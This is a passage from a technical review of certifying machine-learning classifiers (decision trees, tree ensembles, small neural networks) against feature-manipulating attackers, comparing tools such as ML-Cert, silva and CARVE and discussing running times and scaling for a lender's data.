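Partitioning slows the analysis of logistic regression in all six runs (three data sets with two budgets each), as expected, because it tracks more states. ModelAnalyzer has to check each instance against every state, and a logistic regression then needs only a single test, so partitioning can save little time later. But all six neural network runs are faster with partitioning. On Census the gain is only 3% to 5%, which is too small to mean much, since two timings of a 256-leaf Census tree at a budget of 60 differed by more than that (0.73 and 0.64 seconds). On House, partitioning makes the network's analysis eleven times as fast at the highest budget.

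Rival and Mauborgne saw a similar effect in Astrée. On a program of 226,000 lines, each round of the analysis took 334 seconds with partitioning and 134 without. But with partitioning the analysis settled after 51 rounds instead of 282, so the total time fell from 10.4 hours to 4.7. They suggest that a less precise analysis may have to widen a variable's range many more times before the range stops growing. It may also have to follow both branches of a test where a more precise analysis would follow only one.

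The extra rounds can't be the main reason the House network takes 5.7 hours, although Calzavara and colleagues cite them as a reason. Only the attacker's program contains a loop, and ML-Cert analyses it once for the whole test set. The logistic regression on House faces the same attacker, and its entire run without partitioning takes about 4 minutes, so the loop accounts for at most a few minutes of the network's running time.

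The extra branches are a better explanation. Suppose a house has 7,000 square feet of land, and a hidden neuron switches on when the area is slightly larger. With partitioning, the analysis treats the land as fixed, so the neuron stays off and adds no branch. Without partitioning, the neuron may be on or off, and Polka must analyze both cases and merge them into a more complicated polyhedron. The analysis of each later neuron starts from that polyhedron. A tree has branches too, but the analysis doesn't need to merge them because each path ends at a leaf. This may be why partitioning saves much less time on the House tree than on the House network.

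Partitioning doesn't always save time on programs with many branches. In Mauborgne and Rival's earlier tests of Astrée, partitioning reduced the number of rounds for all four programs but lengthened the total analysis time for three of them, in one case from 180 minutes to 330. Only the largest program took less time to analyze, 680 minutes instead of 970. Rival and Mauborgne conclude that no rule predicts the speed of an analysis.

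Partitioning also changes how much the running time grows with the budget. When the budget on House rises from 10 to 40, the time for the network grows by a factor of 7.4 without partitioning and 1.7 with it. Partitioning has the opposite effect on the Census tree. When the budget rises from 10 to 60, the time grows by a factor of 1.4 without partitioning and 3.0 with it. The effect of the budget on certification time therefore depends on both the model and the settings of the analysis.

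### An L∞ attacker with Box and Polka

For the second experiment, Calzavara and colleagues replaced the rules with an L∞ attacker who can raise or lower each of the same four features by as much as one use of its rule would allow. On House, for example, the attacker can add or remove 50 square feet of living space and, at the same time, make the building 10 years older or newer. They ran the analysis once with Polka and once with Box. Little else has to differ between the two runs, because Jeannet and Miné explain that an analyser using Apron can switch domains by changing a single line of code.

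| Data set and model | Seconds, Polka | Seconds, Box | Flagged, Polka | Flagged, Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, decision tree | 0.27 | 0.02 | 492 | 492 |
| Census, logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.01 | 543 | 543 |
| Census, neural network | 3.56 | 0.02 | 552 | 642 |
| House, decision tree | 0.23 | 0.03 | 266 | 267 |
| House, logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.01 | 461 | 461 |
| House, neural network | 1.74 | 0.02 | 277 | 392 |
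| Wine, decision tree | 0.13 | 0.02 | 372 | 372 |
| Wine, logistic regression | 0.03 | 0.01 | 372 | 372 |
| Wine, neural network | 0.61 | 0.01 | 326 | 329 |

Box is faster than Polka in every case, by a factor of roughly 90 for the House network and 180 for the Census network. It updates only two bounds per variable, while Polka maintains lists of inequalities and corners whose exact fractions can become very long.

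Some of Polka's disadvantage comes from the library. Singh, Püschel and Vechev (2017), in *Fast polyhedra abstract domain*, present an implementation that splits a polyhedron into independent parts whenever some of its variables share no inequality. On large programs it ran two to five orders of magnitude faster than earlier implementations, without losing precision. It might help ML-Cert on Census, where the attacker can't change 47 of the 51 features. It would probably help less with large networks, because every hidden neuron depends on the same few changeable features and so links them.

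For logistic regression, Box loses no precision because an L∞ attacker can choose the worst value of each feature separately. Interval arithmetic sums these worst cases, which gives the exact highest score. For a tree, each test splits one range in two, so Box reaches only leaves that the attacker can also reach.

By that argument, the one extra house should not have been flagged, and Calzavara and colleagues do not explain why it was. One possible cause is a tie between a feature's value and a threshold. Miné describes Apron's intervals as ranges that include their endpoints, while its polyhedra can also represent strict inequalities. If an attacker can raise a feature to exactly the threshold but no further, the tree still sends the instance left. Box would also keep that endpoint on the right-hand side and report a path that the instance cannot take.

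Box does worse on networks because it treats the outputs of the neurons as unrelated. Suppose two neurons receive the same input z, between 1 and 3, and the network subtracts one output from the other. Both neurons are always on, so the difference is zero, and Polka finds this exactly. Box records only that each output lies between 1 and 3, so it allows any difference from −2 to 2.

This looseness adds 90 false positives on Census and 115 on House, where the certified loss rises from 0.13 to 0.18. Polka's 277 flags on the House network may also include false positives. For a first estimate, a bound of 0.18 in under a minute may be enough, and a lender could then run Polka on only the flagged instances.

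### Box and a shared budget

Box represents the L∞ attack set exactly because each feature moves independently, but it cannot represent a budget shared across features. On House, each use of a rule takes 5 from the attacker's budget, so a budget of 10 allows two rules once each or one rule twice. The tightest box containing these attacks also includes the attack that uses every rule twice, which would add 100 square feet to each of the three areas, make the building 20 years newer and require a budget of 40.

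This also shows how loose the box can get. If each rule permits any change up to its full step, an attacker with a budget of 40 can reach every point in the tightest box for a budget of 10. For the House tree in the main experiments, the true loss under attack is 0.11 at a budget of 10 and 0.16 at 40. A checker that computed each feature's range separately and then ran Box on the tree should therefore report a loss between 0.11 and 0.16 at a budget of 10. The result would be sound, but most of the increase over the ordinary error rate of 0.10 could be spurious.

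Apron also offers octagons, a domain between these two that can limit the sum or difference of any two variables. Miné gives their worst-case time per operation as cubic in the number of variables. Suppose we rescale the House features so that each rule moves its feature by at most 1. With a budget of 10, octagons can record that any two features together move by at most 2. But they can't limit the sum of four variables, so they still allow all four features to move by 1, at a cost of 20. This is half the cost of the worst attack in the box, but twice the budget. Calzavara and colleagues did not test octagons.

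### More leaves and more neurons

In the third experiment, Calzavara and colleagues analysed trees with 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 leaves and networks with 4, 8, 16 and 32 hidden neurons. They tested each model against the rule-based attacker at the lowest and highest budgets and against the L∞ attacker with both Polka and Box. They stopped analysing any instance that took longer than 30 seconds.

On Census, quadrupling the number of leaves in a tree adds only about half to the average analysis time. Going from 256 to 1,024 leaves raises it from 0.21 to 0.31 seconds at the lowest budget and from 0.64 to 1.01 seconds at the highest. The analysis never visits leaves that the attacker can't reach. A balanced tree has 8 tests on each path with 256 leaves and 10 with 1,024, so an instance that the attacker can barely change goes through only two more tests in the larger tree. Raising the budget from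 10 to 60 roughly triples the time for both sizes of tree.

Size affects running time far more for neural networks analysed with Polka. Calzavara and colleagues describe networks with 32 neurons as challenging on all three data sets at the highest budget, especially on Census. Judging by the time axes of their plots, the slowest average times are above 7 seconds on Wine and around 20 seconds or more on House and Census. An 8-neuron network takes about 0.6 seconds on Wine, so using four times as many neurons multiplies the time by more than ten.

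With Box and the L∞ attacker, the slowest result was 0.07 seconds per instance, for the 32-neuron Census network. The 8-neuron network took 0.02 seconds, so the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons.

The 30-second limit makes the slow averages hard to interpret. Suppose 60 of 100 instances take 10 seconds each and the other 40 would take 5 minutes each. The true average is 126 seconds. Recording each stopped instance as 30 seconds gives an average of 18 seconds, and leaving those instances out gives 10. Calzavara and colleagues do not say how they counted stopped instances, but either method makes the average too low. No average can exceed 30 seconds, so the curve for a hard setting must flatten as it approaches the limit, even if the true time keeps rising steeply.

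A stopped instance also has no certificate, so a sound tool must count it as possibly attackable. An average of 20 seconds could mean that every instance finished or, if stopped instances count as 30 seconds, that almost two-thirds did not, which would make the certified loss useless. The published results of this experiment include times but not the number of flagged or stopped instances.

### Is the attacker or the model harder to analyse?

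Calzavara and colleagues conclude from the third experiment that the difficulty seems "more related to the attacker rather than to the ML model itself", because Box handles L∞ attackers quickly even when the model is a neural network. But that comparison changes both the attacker and the abstract domain. The first two experiments use the same types and sizes of model, so we can compare their times to separate these effects. The table gives seconds per instance, with partitioning on for the rule-based attacker.

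| Data set and model | Rules, lowest budget, Polka | Rules, highest budget, Polka | L∞, Polka | L∞, Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, decision tree | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Census, neural network | 2.41 | 8.27 | 3.56 | 0.02 |
| House, decision tree | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| House, neural network | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.74 | 0.02 |
| Wine, decision tree | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Wine, neural network | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

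When Polka is used throughout, the L∞ attacker isn't especially quick to analyse. The House network takes twice as long to analyse against it as against the rule-based attacker with the highest budget, and the Wine network takes slightly longer. Only the third network, for Census, is clearly faster against the L∞ attacker. For the trees, the L∞ times lie between those for the rule-based attacker's lowest and highest budgets. The change from Polka to Box accounts for nearly all of the speed that Calzavara and colleagues attribute to the attacker.

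The model also affects the running time more than their conclusion suggests. With Polka, replacing the Census tree with the network multiplies the time by 10 to 13, while changing the attacker multiplies it by at most 3.4. On House, the model changes the time by a factor of 3.3 to 7.6 and the attacker by at most 3.5. The two effects are of similar size only on Wine. With Box, the network takes no longer than the tree, but the analysis of the network is then much less precise on Census and House.

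The attacks also differ in strength. On House, the L∞ attacker can defeat the logistic regression on 461 instances. The rule-based attacker can do so on at most 374, even with a budget of 40, which allows eight uses of a rule. This is probably because the L∞ attacker has no preconditions to meet. Two attackers who change the same features can therefore leave very different numbers of branches open.

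The conclusion is still partly true, because the attacker determines whether a fast domain can describe the attack set without loss. Complexity theory allows a cleaner test because it can hold the model fixed and change only the attacker. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this for exact verification under all Lp distances. Under every distance, the check takes linear time for a single tree and is NP-complete for an ensemble of trees. The attacker matters only for ensembles of decision stumps (trees with a single test), where the check takes polynomial time under L∞ but is NP-complete under distances such as L1, which add up the changes to all features.

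Their proof uses the knapsack problem, like the earlier proof for boosted ensembles, because an L1 attacker has to choose which thresholds to cross. An L∞ attacker doesn't have to choose, since every threshold within ε is available at once.

A shared budget does not always make stumps hard to check, though. Wang and colleagues also consider an attacker who may change a fixed number of features by any amount. Each changed feature uses the same amount of the budget, so the checker can compute the most harmful change to each feature, sort the results and take the worst ones. Stumps become hard to check when the attacker has to weigh changes that use different amounts of the budget.

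The ML-Cert experiments do not include a rule-based attacker analysed with Box, which would help to settle the question for networks. One could compute the tightest box around the attacks for each instance and pass it to the existing analysis. Box does the same arithmetic wherever its ranges come from, so an 8-neuron network would probably still take about 0.02 seconds per instance. The number of extra false positives would show how much precision Box loses by ignoring the shared budget.

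## Evidence from other verifiers of tree ensembles and neural networks

The largest models in the ML-Cert experiments were a tree with 1,024 leaves and a network with 32 hidden neurons. Many classifiers are far bigger, with a hundred trees or millions of weights. Verifiers exist for models of that size, but almost all assume a distance-based attacker, usually L∞, so the distance bound ε takes the place of the budget.

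### Exact checks of tree ensembles with boxes

An analysis of a tree ensemble must track how the trees' votes are linked. Ranzato and Zanella (2020) solved this problem for L∞ attackers in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. Their tool, silva, uses boxes, the same abstract domain as the Box runs of ML-Cert, but produces no false positives.

silva starts with the box of all inputs that the attacker can reach. In each tree, it finds the leaves that overlap this box, and it adds up the lowest and highest scores that those leaves could give each label. If the correct label wins even in the worst case, the box is safe. If it loses even in the best case, every point in the box is a successful attack, and silva reports the box as a counterexample. Otherwise silva cuts the box along the leaves of one tree and examines each piece again, using the next tree for the next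 cut.

In the earlier example of three trees, the first votes +1 when x1 is at most 5, the second votes +1 when x1 is above 5, and the third never does. If the attacker can move x1 anywhere in [4, 6], a majority for +1 looks possible. silva splits the range at 5. Only the first tree votes +1 on [4, 5], and only the second does on (5, 6], so the majority is −1 on both pieces, which completes the proof.

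Ranzato and Zanella use intervals that may include or exclude their endpoints, because if silva could represent only closed intervals, the second piece would be [5, 6] instead of (5, 6]. Both trees might still vote +1 on [5, 6], and further cuts at 5 would not help. The same change would probably remove Box's one false positive on the House tree, if a tie with a threshold caused it.

The check is complete because each test compares one feature with a number, so cutting a box at a test gives two boxes that together cover exactly the original. After passing through every tree, a piece lies in a single leaf of each, so its scores are constant. Completeness also requires the attack set to be a box, which is true of L∞ attacks but not of a budget that several features share. Like ML-Cert, silva avoids listing attacks. For a handwritten digit from the MNIST data set, with 784 pixels that can each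 get one step lighter or darker, the box contains up to 3^784 images. The number of pieces can still grow exponentially with the number of trees, as expected for an NP-hard problem.

### Running time by number of trees and depth

Ranzato and Zanella measured this growth on Sensorless, a 48-feature data set of electric drive signals, keeping ε at 0.01. The table shows how many seconds silva took to check 10,000 test instances on random forests, which are ensembles of independently trained trees.

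| Trees | Depth up to 5 | Depth up to 10 | Depth up to 15 | Depth up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 20 | 26 | 21 |
| 25 | 6 | 63 | 117 | 85 |
| 30 | 20 | 213 | 357 | 532 |
| 35 | 48 | 833 | 1,517 | 1,459 |

At depth 10, the time grows by a factor of 3.2 from 20 to 25 trees, 3.4 from 25 to 30, and 3.9 from 30 to 35. Under polynomial growth, these factors would shrink as trees were added. The overall increase from 20 to 35 trees is a factor of 42, which would require a polynomial of nearly the seventh degree. The depth limit affects the time a lot between 5 and 10 and much less beyond that, probably because most branches end before they reach it.

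Gradient-boosted ensembles, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, took longer still on this data. With 30 trees of depth 7, the test set took almost seven hours. With 25 trees of depth 7, silva finished 99.79% of the 10,000 instances in under 30 seconds each, but eight took more than five minutes, and the slowest took 23 minutes. Those eight account for at least 42% of the total time. For ML-Cert we have only the average time per instance, which can hide a few very slow instances like these.

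On MNIST, Ranzato and Zanella compared silva with VoTE, an earlier verifier by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani that also refines a partition of the input space into boxes. silva was usually faster: 1.8 times as fast on a random forest of 50 trees (4,353 seconds against 7,704) and 6.6 times as fast on a boosted ensemble of 100 trees. VoTE was faster on one forest of 25 trees, taking 11 seconds against 20. On the largest models, VoTE exceeded the overall limit of seven hours. silva finished in about two and a half hours, but its limit of 60 seconds per instance left some instances undecided. The two tools did not check identical models, because training is random, and the shares of robust instances differ by up to 3.6 percentage points. Ranzato and Zanella could not explain this gap, so the smaller differences in speed are weak evidence of which tool is faster.

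Verification time also grows steeply with a different kind of exact verifier. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) verified random forests using a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The forests had 5 to 125 trees with depths of 3 to 9, and the tabular data included credit applications, fraud reports and the income data set Adult. Verification time grew "exponentially or with some large polynomial" in both the depth and the number of trees. Using a tenth as many trees reduced computation by a factor of between 10 and more than 1,000.

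Their ε varied between models, though, because they looked for the ε at which attacks succeed on about a tenth of the instances that each model otherwise classifies correctly. On the larger data sets, this ε fell as the trees got deeper. The deeper forests therefore took longer to verify even against a weaker attacker, which makes the effect of depth more convincing.

Results differ on which kind of ensemble is easier to verify. Gerlach and colleagues found boosted trees about ten times as fast to verify as random forests. With silva, boosted trees were slower on Sensorless but far faster on MNIST, where 50 boosted trees of depth 10 took one second and a random forest of the same size took 4,353, so size alone is evidently a poor guide to running time. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that the way a training method chooses its thresholds also matters, but they could not separate this from differences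 in the sizes of their tuned models.

Exact search can also handle much larger ensembles if it has to run only once per model. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, looked for places where a small increase in one feature flips the output and a further small increase flips it back. They proved this problem NP-complete even for trees of depth 4, but their tool handled most ensembles of up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 within about an hour and a half. That time is for one search over the whole input space. A lender with 2,000 test instances would need 2,000 searches, although each would cover a much smaller region.

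### Ensembles trained for easy verification

Another way to avoid exponential growth is to train only ensembles that a fast algorithm can verify. Calzavara and colleagues propose "large-spread" ensembles for this purpose. If the attacker can move each feature by at most ε, any two thresholds for the same feature in different trees must lie more than 2ε apart. In the earlier example with ε = 2 and thresholds at 10, 12 and 17, the first two are too close together, while 12 and 17 are far enough apart.

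Under this condition, the attacker can push a feature past thresholds in at most one tree, so attacks on different trees change different features and can't interfere with each other. The verifier finds the smallest attack on each tree separately, sorts these attacks by size, and checks whether enough of them fit within the attacker's budget to change the majority vote. For N nodes and m trees, this takes time proportional to N + m log m.

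Ordinary training doesn't produce such ensembles. In the random forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained, every pair of trees broke the condition, because the trees tend to reuse the same important features and thresholds. Their algorithm trains more trees than it needs, picks those that overlap least, and moves the remaining thresholds slightly apart. This can fail, and it can reduce accuracy.

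In the best-known timing from this work, a new tool, CARVE, took 129 seconds on a large-spread ensemble, while silva took 14,448 seconds on an ordinary random forest. The task was to tell the MNIST digits 2 and 6 apart with ε = 0.015, and both models had 101 trees of depth 6. Because the models differed, the figures compare two ways of obtaining a verified classifier rather than the speed of the two tools on the same model.

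The ratio also depends on when the experimenters stopped silva. With a limit of two minutes per instance, silva took 22,220 seconds in total and left 168 of about 4,200 instances undecided. Those 168 would account for 20,160 of the seconds. The instances silva finished took it roughly half a second each, about 17 times as long as CARVE. A higher limit would have increased the published ratio but decided few more instances, since 166 were still undecided after ten minutes each.

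The restriction did not reduce accuracy on MNIST (0.99 for both models), but on a malware data set accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.88 at the largest ε. On Webspam, a collection of spam and non-spam web pages, an ordinary forest reached 0.94, while the large-spread ensembles reached 0.91, 0.89 and 0.85 as ε rose from 0.0002 to 0.0006. A larger ε forces the thresholds further apart and leaves the training algorithm fewer to choose from, so allowing for a stronger attacker lowers these models' accuracy instead of increasing verification time.

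*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* extends the idea to gradient boosting and loses much less accuracy. Under L∞, the restricted ensembles matched the accuracy of ordinary ones to two decimal places on all three data sets. Under other distances, the largest loss was 0.03. The training algorithm bans any threshold too close to one used by an earlier tree, rather than moving thresholds afterward, so later trees can adapt to the ban as they are built.

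*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* also comes closest to measuring how silva's running time changes as ε grows. The table gives the time in seconds for 500 instances. CARVE-GBM is the new tool for the restricted ensembles, and silva ran on ordinary boosted ensembles with the same number of trees and nodes.

| Data set | ε | silva | CARVE-GBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.005 | 172 | 12 |
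| Fashion-MNIST | 0.010 | 290 | 3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 3,448 | 4 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 1 | 13 |
| MNIST | 0.02 | 4 | 4 |
| MNIST | 0.03 | 3 | 3 |
| Webspam | 0.0004 | 216 | 5 |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 989 | 4 |
| Webspam | 0.0008 | 2,142 | 4 |

Tripling ε on Fashion-MNIST multiplies silva's running time by 20, and doubling it on Webspam multiplies the time by 10. A larger ε gives a wider box, which overlaps more leaves in every tree, and the number of leaf combinations is the product of these leaf counts. On MNIST, ε makes almost no difference, and the experimenters have no clear explanation.

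The models in different rows also differ in size, because each restricted ensemble was trained for its own ε. This probably makes the effect of ε look smaller than it is. CARVE-GBM's running time under L∞ is proportional to the number of nodes, and it fell from 12 seconds to 4 on Fashion-MNIST, which suggests that the models shrank while silva's time rose. Time limits may also hide some of the growth in silva's time. If the ten-second limit set for silva elsewhere applied here, no total could exceed 5,000 seconds.

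That limit also made silva's results much less useful. On Webspam with ε = 0.0008, so many instances timed out that the share of robust instances could be anything from 0.61 to 0.97. CARVE-GBM gave an exact 0.96 for its own model. When an exact verifier runs out of time, the lender is left with the same kind of uncertainty as when an abstract one reports false positives. Here the uncertainty is far larger than any ML-Cert showed for a single tree.

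### Undecided neurons and case splits

For neural networks, the growth in running time comes from ReLU neurons that could be on or off depending on the attack. In the first hidden layer, an L∞ attacker can shift a neuron's weighted sum z by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, the same bound as for the score of a logistic regression. If that shift cannot change the sign of z, the neuron stays in the same state and behaves linearly under every attack. Otherwise, its state is undecided, and an exact verifier may have to consider both cases.

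Suppose three neurons have sums of 0.3, −1 and 2, and each neuron's absolute weights add up to 2. At ε = 0.1 the attacker can shift each sum by up to 0.2, which leaves no neuron undecided. The first neuron is undecided at ε = 0.2, the first two at 0.6, and all three at 1.1. The number of on-off patterns to consider rises from 1 to at most 2, 4 and then 8. The effect builds up in deeper layers, because undecided neurons widen the range of inputs that the next layer receives.

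A rule-based budget works the same way. With a budget K, the attacker can shift z by at most K times the largest shift per unit of budget. A larger budget can therefore add undecided neurons but never remove them, until the preconditions prevent further changes or every neuron is undecided.

Current verifiers use branch and bound to avoid going through all the patterns. They first compute bounds that are quick to obtain, and split an undecided neuron into its two cases only if those bounds are too loose. For example, the two neurons in the earlier network receive the same input z, between −1 and 1. The difference between their outputs is always zero, and a proof has to show that it stays below 0.25.

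To bound the difference, the verifier replaces each undecided ReLU with two straight lines, an upper bound of (z + 1)/2 and a lower bound of αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. The difference is then at most (z + 1)/2 − αz. The best choice, α = 1/2, gives a bound of 0.5, which is too loose for a proof. The verifier therefore splits on the first neuron. Both neurons output 0 if z is at most zero and z if it is at least zero, so the difference is zero in either case. One split thus completes the proof that Polka could not find. The split is in effect trace partitioning inside the network, applied only where the proof requires it.

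In the worst case, the verifier still has to split on every undecided neuron. Instances are likely to be hardest when ε is close to the size of the smallest successful attack. The first bounds are often enough to prove robustness when ε is well below that size, and a quick search often finds an attack that disproves it when ε is well above. Running time can therefore rise with ε and then fall.

### Results from the 2026 competition

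The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verification tools each year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, whose main track had 3,373 instances, each made up of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and scores zero if it runs out of time. The table shows four of the thirteen tools.

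| Tool | Method | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with branch and bound | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | several domains with branch and bound | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | abstract interpretation with branch and bound | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| SuperSimple | linear bounds without branching | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the instances. It tunes the slopes α of the lower lines by gradient ascent and uses a method called β-CROWN to include the conditions from each split in the bounds. Vibecheck, which its developers produced in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second.

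SuperSimple is a basic entry that Kaulen built as a baseline. It searches for an attack, then tries linear bounds from the same software library that α,β-CROWN uses, and stops if these fail. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so the more elaborate tools gain mostly in proofs. Not all of this gain is due to branching, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and α,β-CROWN had one.

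PyRAT combines abstract interpretation with exact verification. It represents sets of values as zonotopes, shapes that can capture some linear relations between neurons, as polyhedra can, but with much less computation. Its developers state in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer on ReLU networks. For small problems, it splits input ranges instead of neurons. This might suit verification against a lender's attacker, who can change only four features however many neurons the network has.

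The two networks in the safeNLP benchmark are fairly similar to those in the ML-Cert experiments. They classify sentences, and each has 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons. The attack set is a box, and tools have 20 seconds for each of the 1,080 instances. Because α,β-CROWN left only 209 instances unsettled in the whole track, it must have settled at least 871 of these. ML-Cert with Polka struggled even with 32 neurons under a 30-second limit. α,β-CROWN had a graphics processor and an easier attack set, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that general polyhedra are a poor choice for networks of this size.

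The 94% does not give the success rate on ordinary test sets, because the people who propose benchmarks often remove instances that simple methods can solve, and some deliberately construct hard ones. The benchmark Relusplitter, for example, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more undecided neurons, which makes a given property harder to prove. This is good evidence that undecided neurons themselves slow verification, since neither the function nor the attacker changes.

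Another benchmark includes results on complete test sets. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image on networks that classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and were trained to be both robust and easy to certify.

| Network | ε (brightness steps out of 255) | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| wide | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
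| standard | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| wide | 8 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The larger ε left fewer instances undecided. This doesn't contradict the argument about undecided neurons, because each network was trained for its own ε. Training against a stronger attacker probably pushes more neurons firmly on or off. It also greatly lowers accuracy. These networks misclassify over 40% of the images with no attacker present, and those images require no proof. Isolating the effect of ε on running time would require keeping the network fixed, as in the ML-Cert experiments with increasing budgets.

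The undecided instances also make it hard to say which network is safer. With ε = 2, the wide network resists every attack on somewhere between 60.3% and 74.6% of images, and the standard network on between 66.0% and 72.6%. The 1,433 unfinished runs on the wide network took about 17 days of computation.

The competition also tests whether the tools are sound in practice. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. They list none for Vibecheck or PyRAT. ML-Cert has not been tested this way and could have similar faults.

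### Budgets that several features share

Nearly all of these results are for L∞ attackers, but an attacker with a rule budget is more like an L0 attacker, who may change at most k features by any amount.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* reports timings for this attacker with k = 1, 2 and 3. The exact solver, a mixed-integer program, took 902 seconds at each budget on Webspam and 23 seconds at each on Fashion-MNIST. CARVE-GBM took one or two seconds throughout. We would expect the exact solver's time to stay constant if it searches for the smallest successful attack and compares it with k only at the end, as the leaf-by-leaf check does for a single tree. CARVE-GBM's worst-case time grows only in proportion to the budget. However, three budgets are too few to reveal a trend, and every change uses the same amount of this attacker's budget.

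Costs can be unequal under the L1 distance. CARVE-GBM then solves a knapsack problem using a table with a column for every possible amount of change. It must first convert decimals to whole numbers, and each extra decimal place makes the table ten times as wide. One remedy is to round the distances down and the budget up. This makes the attacker in the calculation slightly stronger than the real one, so the verifier may report a false positive but never misses an attack. A lender whose rules have costs with many decimal places could round in the same way.

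Two experiments on Twitter spam also use estimates of how much it costs a spammer to change each feature. Earlier researchers made these estimates and marked 8 of the 15 features of an account and 4 of the 25 features of a link as cheap. Among other properties, CARVE-GBM checks that the score can't fall too far, however the spammer changes the cheap features. It verified this for 4,000 accounts in one second and for 63,401 links in eight. But the costs are used only to sort the features into cheap and expensive, and the spammer has no budget to divide among them, so these timings can't show how running time depends on a budget.

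Gerlach and colleagues work with credit data, which is close to the lender's problem, but they number the categories and treat the differences between the numbers as distances. With three or more marital statuses, the order of the list therefore determines which false answer counts as a small change. They mention distances better suited to tabular data as future work.

None of these studies runs ML-Cert or uses rewriting rules, so they give no direct comparison of speed under the same attacker. Comparing the published times across papers would be misleading. Ranzato and Zanella used a desktop processor, Gerlach and colleagues used a single server core, and the leading competition tools used graphics processors. The time limits range from 1 to 1,000 seconds per instance, and most of the data are images in which the attacker can change every pixel.

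Some of the methods would still carry over to rules. If every rule permits any change up to its full step, one box for each combination of rules that uses the whole budget is enough to cover the attack set, as in the exact check of a network. silva can check each box exactly, which for the four Census rules would take at most 5 runs per instance at a budget of 10 and 140 at a budget of 60. The boxes would also get larger as the budget grew.

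A better method would use silva's pieces. Each piece is a box, so the cost of reaching it is the sum of the costs for the separate features, as it is for a leaf of a single tree. A modified silva could start from the smallest box that contains all the attacks and discard every piece that costs more than the budget to reach. It would then need only one run per instance, and the result would still be exact.

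Large-spread ensembles could be adapted too. On House, a budget of 40 lets the attacker add at most 400 square feet to the living space, so thresholds for that feature in different trees would have to lie at least 400 square feet apart. The verifier could then find the smallest budget needed to attack each tree, sort these amounts, and add up the smallest ones until the majority changes. Its running time would hardly depend on the attacker's budget. But a higher budget would again force the thresholds further apart, and with only a few thresholds left for living space, the ensemble might predict house prices badly.

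## Limits on large data sets

The three data sets in the ML-Cert experiments had between 6,497 and 29,169 instances, at most 51 features, and four rules each. A lender's data could have more applicants, more features per applicant, or more features that an applicant can falsify. The published running times can be extrapolated only to more applicants.

### More instances

ML-Cert analyses the attacker once and then checks each test instance separately, so the total time is roughly the average time per instance multiplied by the size of the test set. For the Census tree at a budget of 60, 0.95 seconds per instance times about 2,917 instances gives 46 minutes. The table applies the same calculation to larger test sets, assuming the same models, budget and machine, so its last two columns are estimates.

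| Census model, budget 60 | Seconds per instance | 2,917 instances | 100,000 instances | One million instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.40 | 19 minutes | 11 hours | 5 days |
| Decision tree | 0.95 | 46 minutes | 26 hours | 11 days |
| Neural network | 8.63 | 7 hours | 10 days | 100 days |

If a lender has a million records and keeps a tenth of them for testing, as Calzavara and colleagues did on Census, the column for 100,000 instances applies. Each instance can be certified separately, so the lender can also divide them among machines that each hold a copy of the attacker's inequalities. With 100 machines, certifying a million instances would take under three hours for the tree and about a day for the network.

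The weakest assumption is that the model stays the same as the data set grows. More training data often justifies a larger model, which takes longer to analyse. This matters little for trees, but the analysis time for networks rose steeply with the number of neurons, so the estimate of 100 days could be far too low.

Enumeration also checks each instance separately, and at a budget of 60 it would take about 34 days to check a million Census instances. Both methods' running times grow in the same proportion as instances are added, so the number of instances hardly affects the choice between them.

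### More features

Features that the attacker can't change should add little running time, but they may slow ML-Cert down if Polka stores two variables for each. A tool could remove them first. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this for trees. If an applicant's age is fixed at 55, every test on age has a known outcome, so the program deletes the test and keeps only the branch this applicant takes. On Census, the four rules fix 47 of the 51 features, and pruning the tree this way would not hide any attack. Nobody has measured how much time it would save ML-Cert.

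Adding features that the attacker can change means adding rules, and each new rule can double the number of states from trace partitioning. Every published run used four rules, so the timings can't be used to predict whether ten would take minutes or months. Runs with six, eight and ten rules on a few hundred instances would be more useful than runs with four rules on more instances.

### Checking in two stages

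A fast, imprecise check can clear the easy instances, so that a slow, precise check runs only on the rest. If the fast check takes *a* seconds per instance, the slow one takes *c* seconds, and the fast check leaves a share *s* of the instances unresolved, the average time per instance is about *a* + *s*·*c* seconds.

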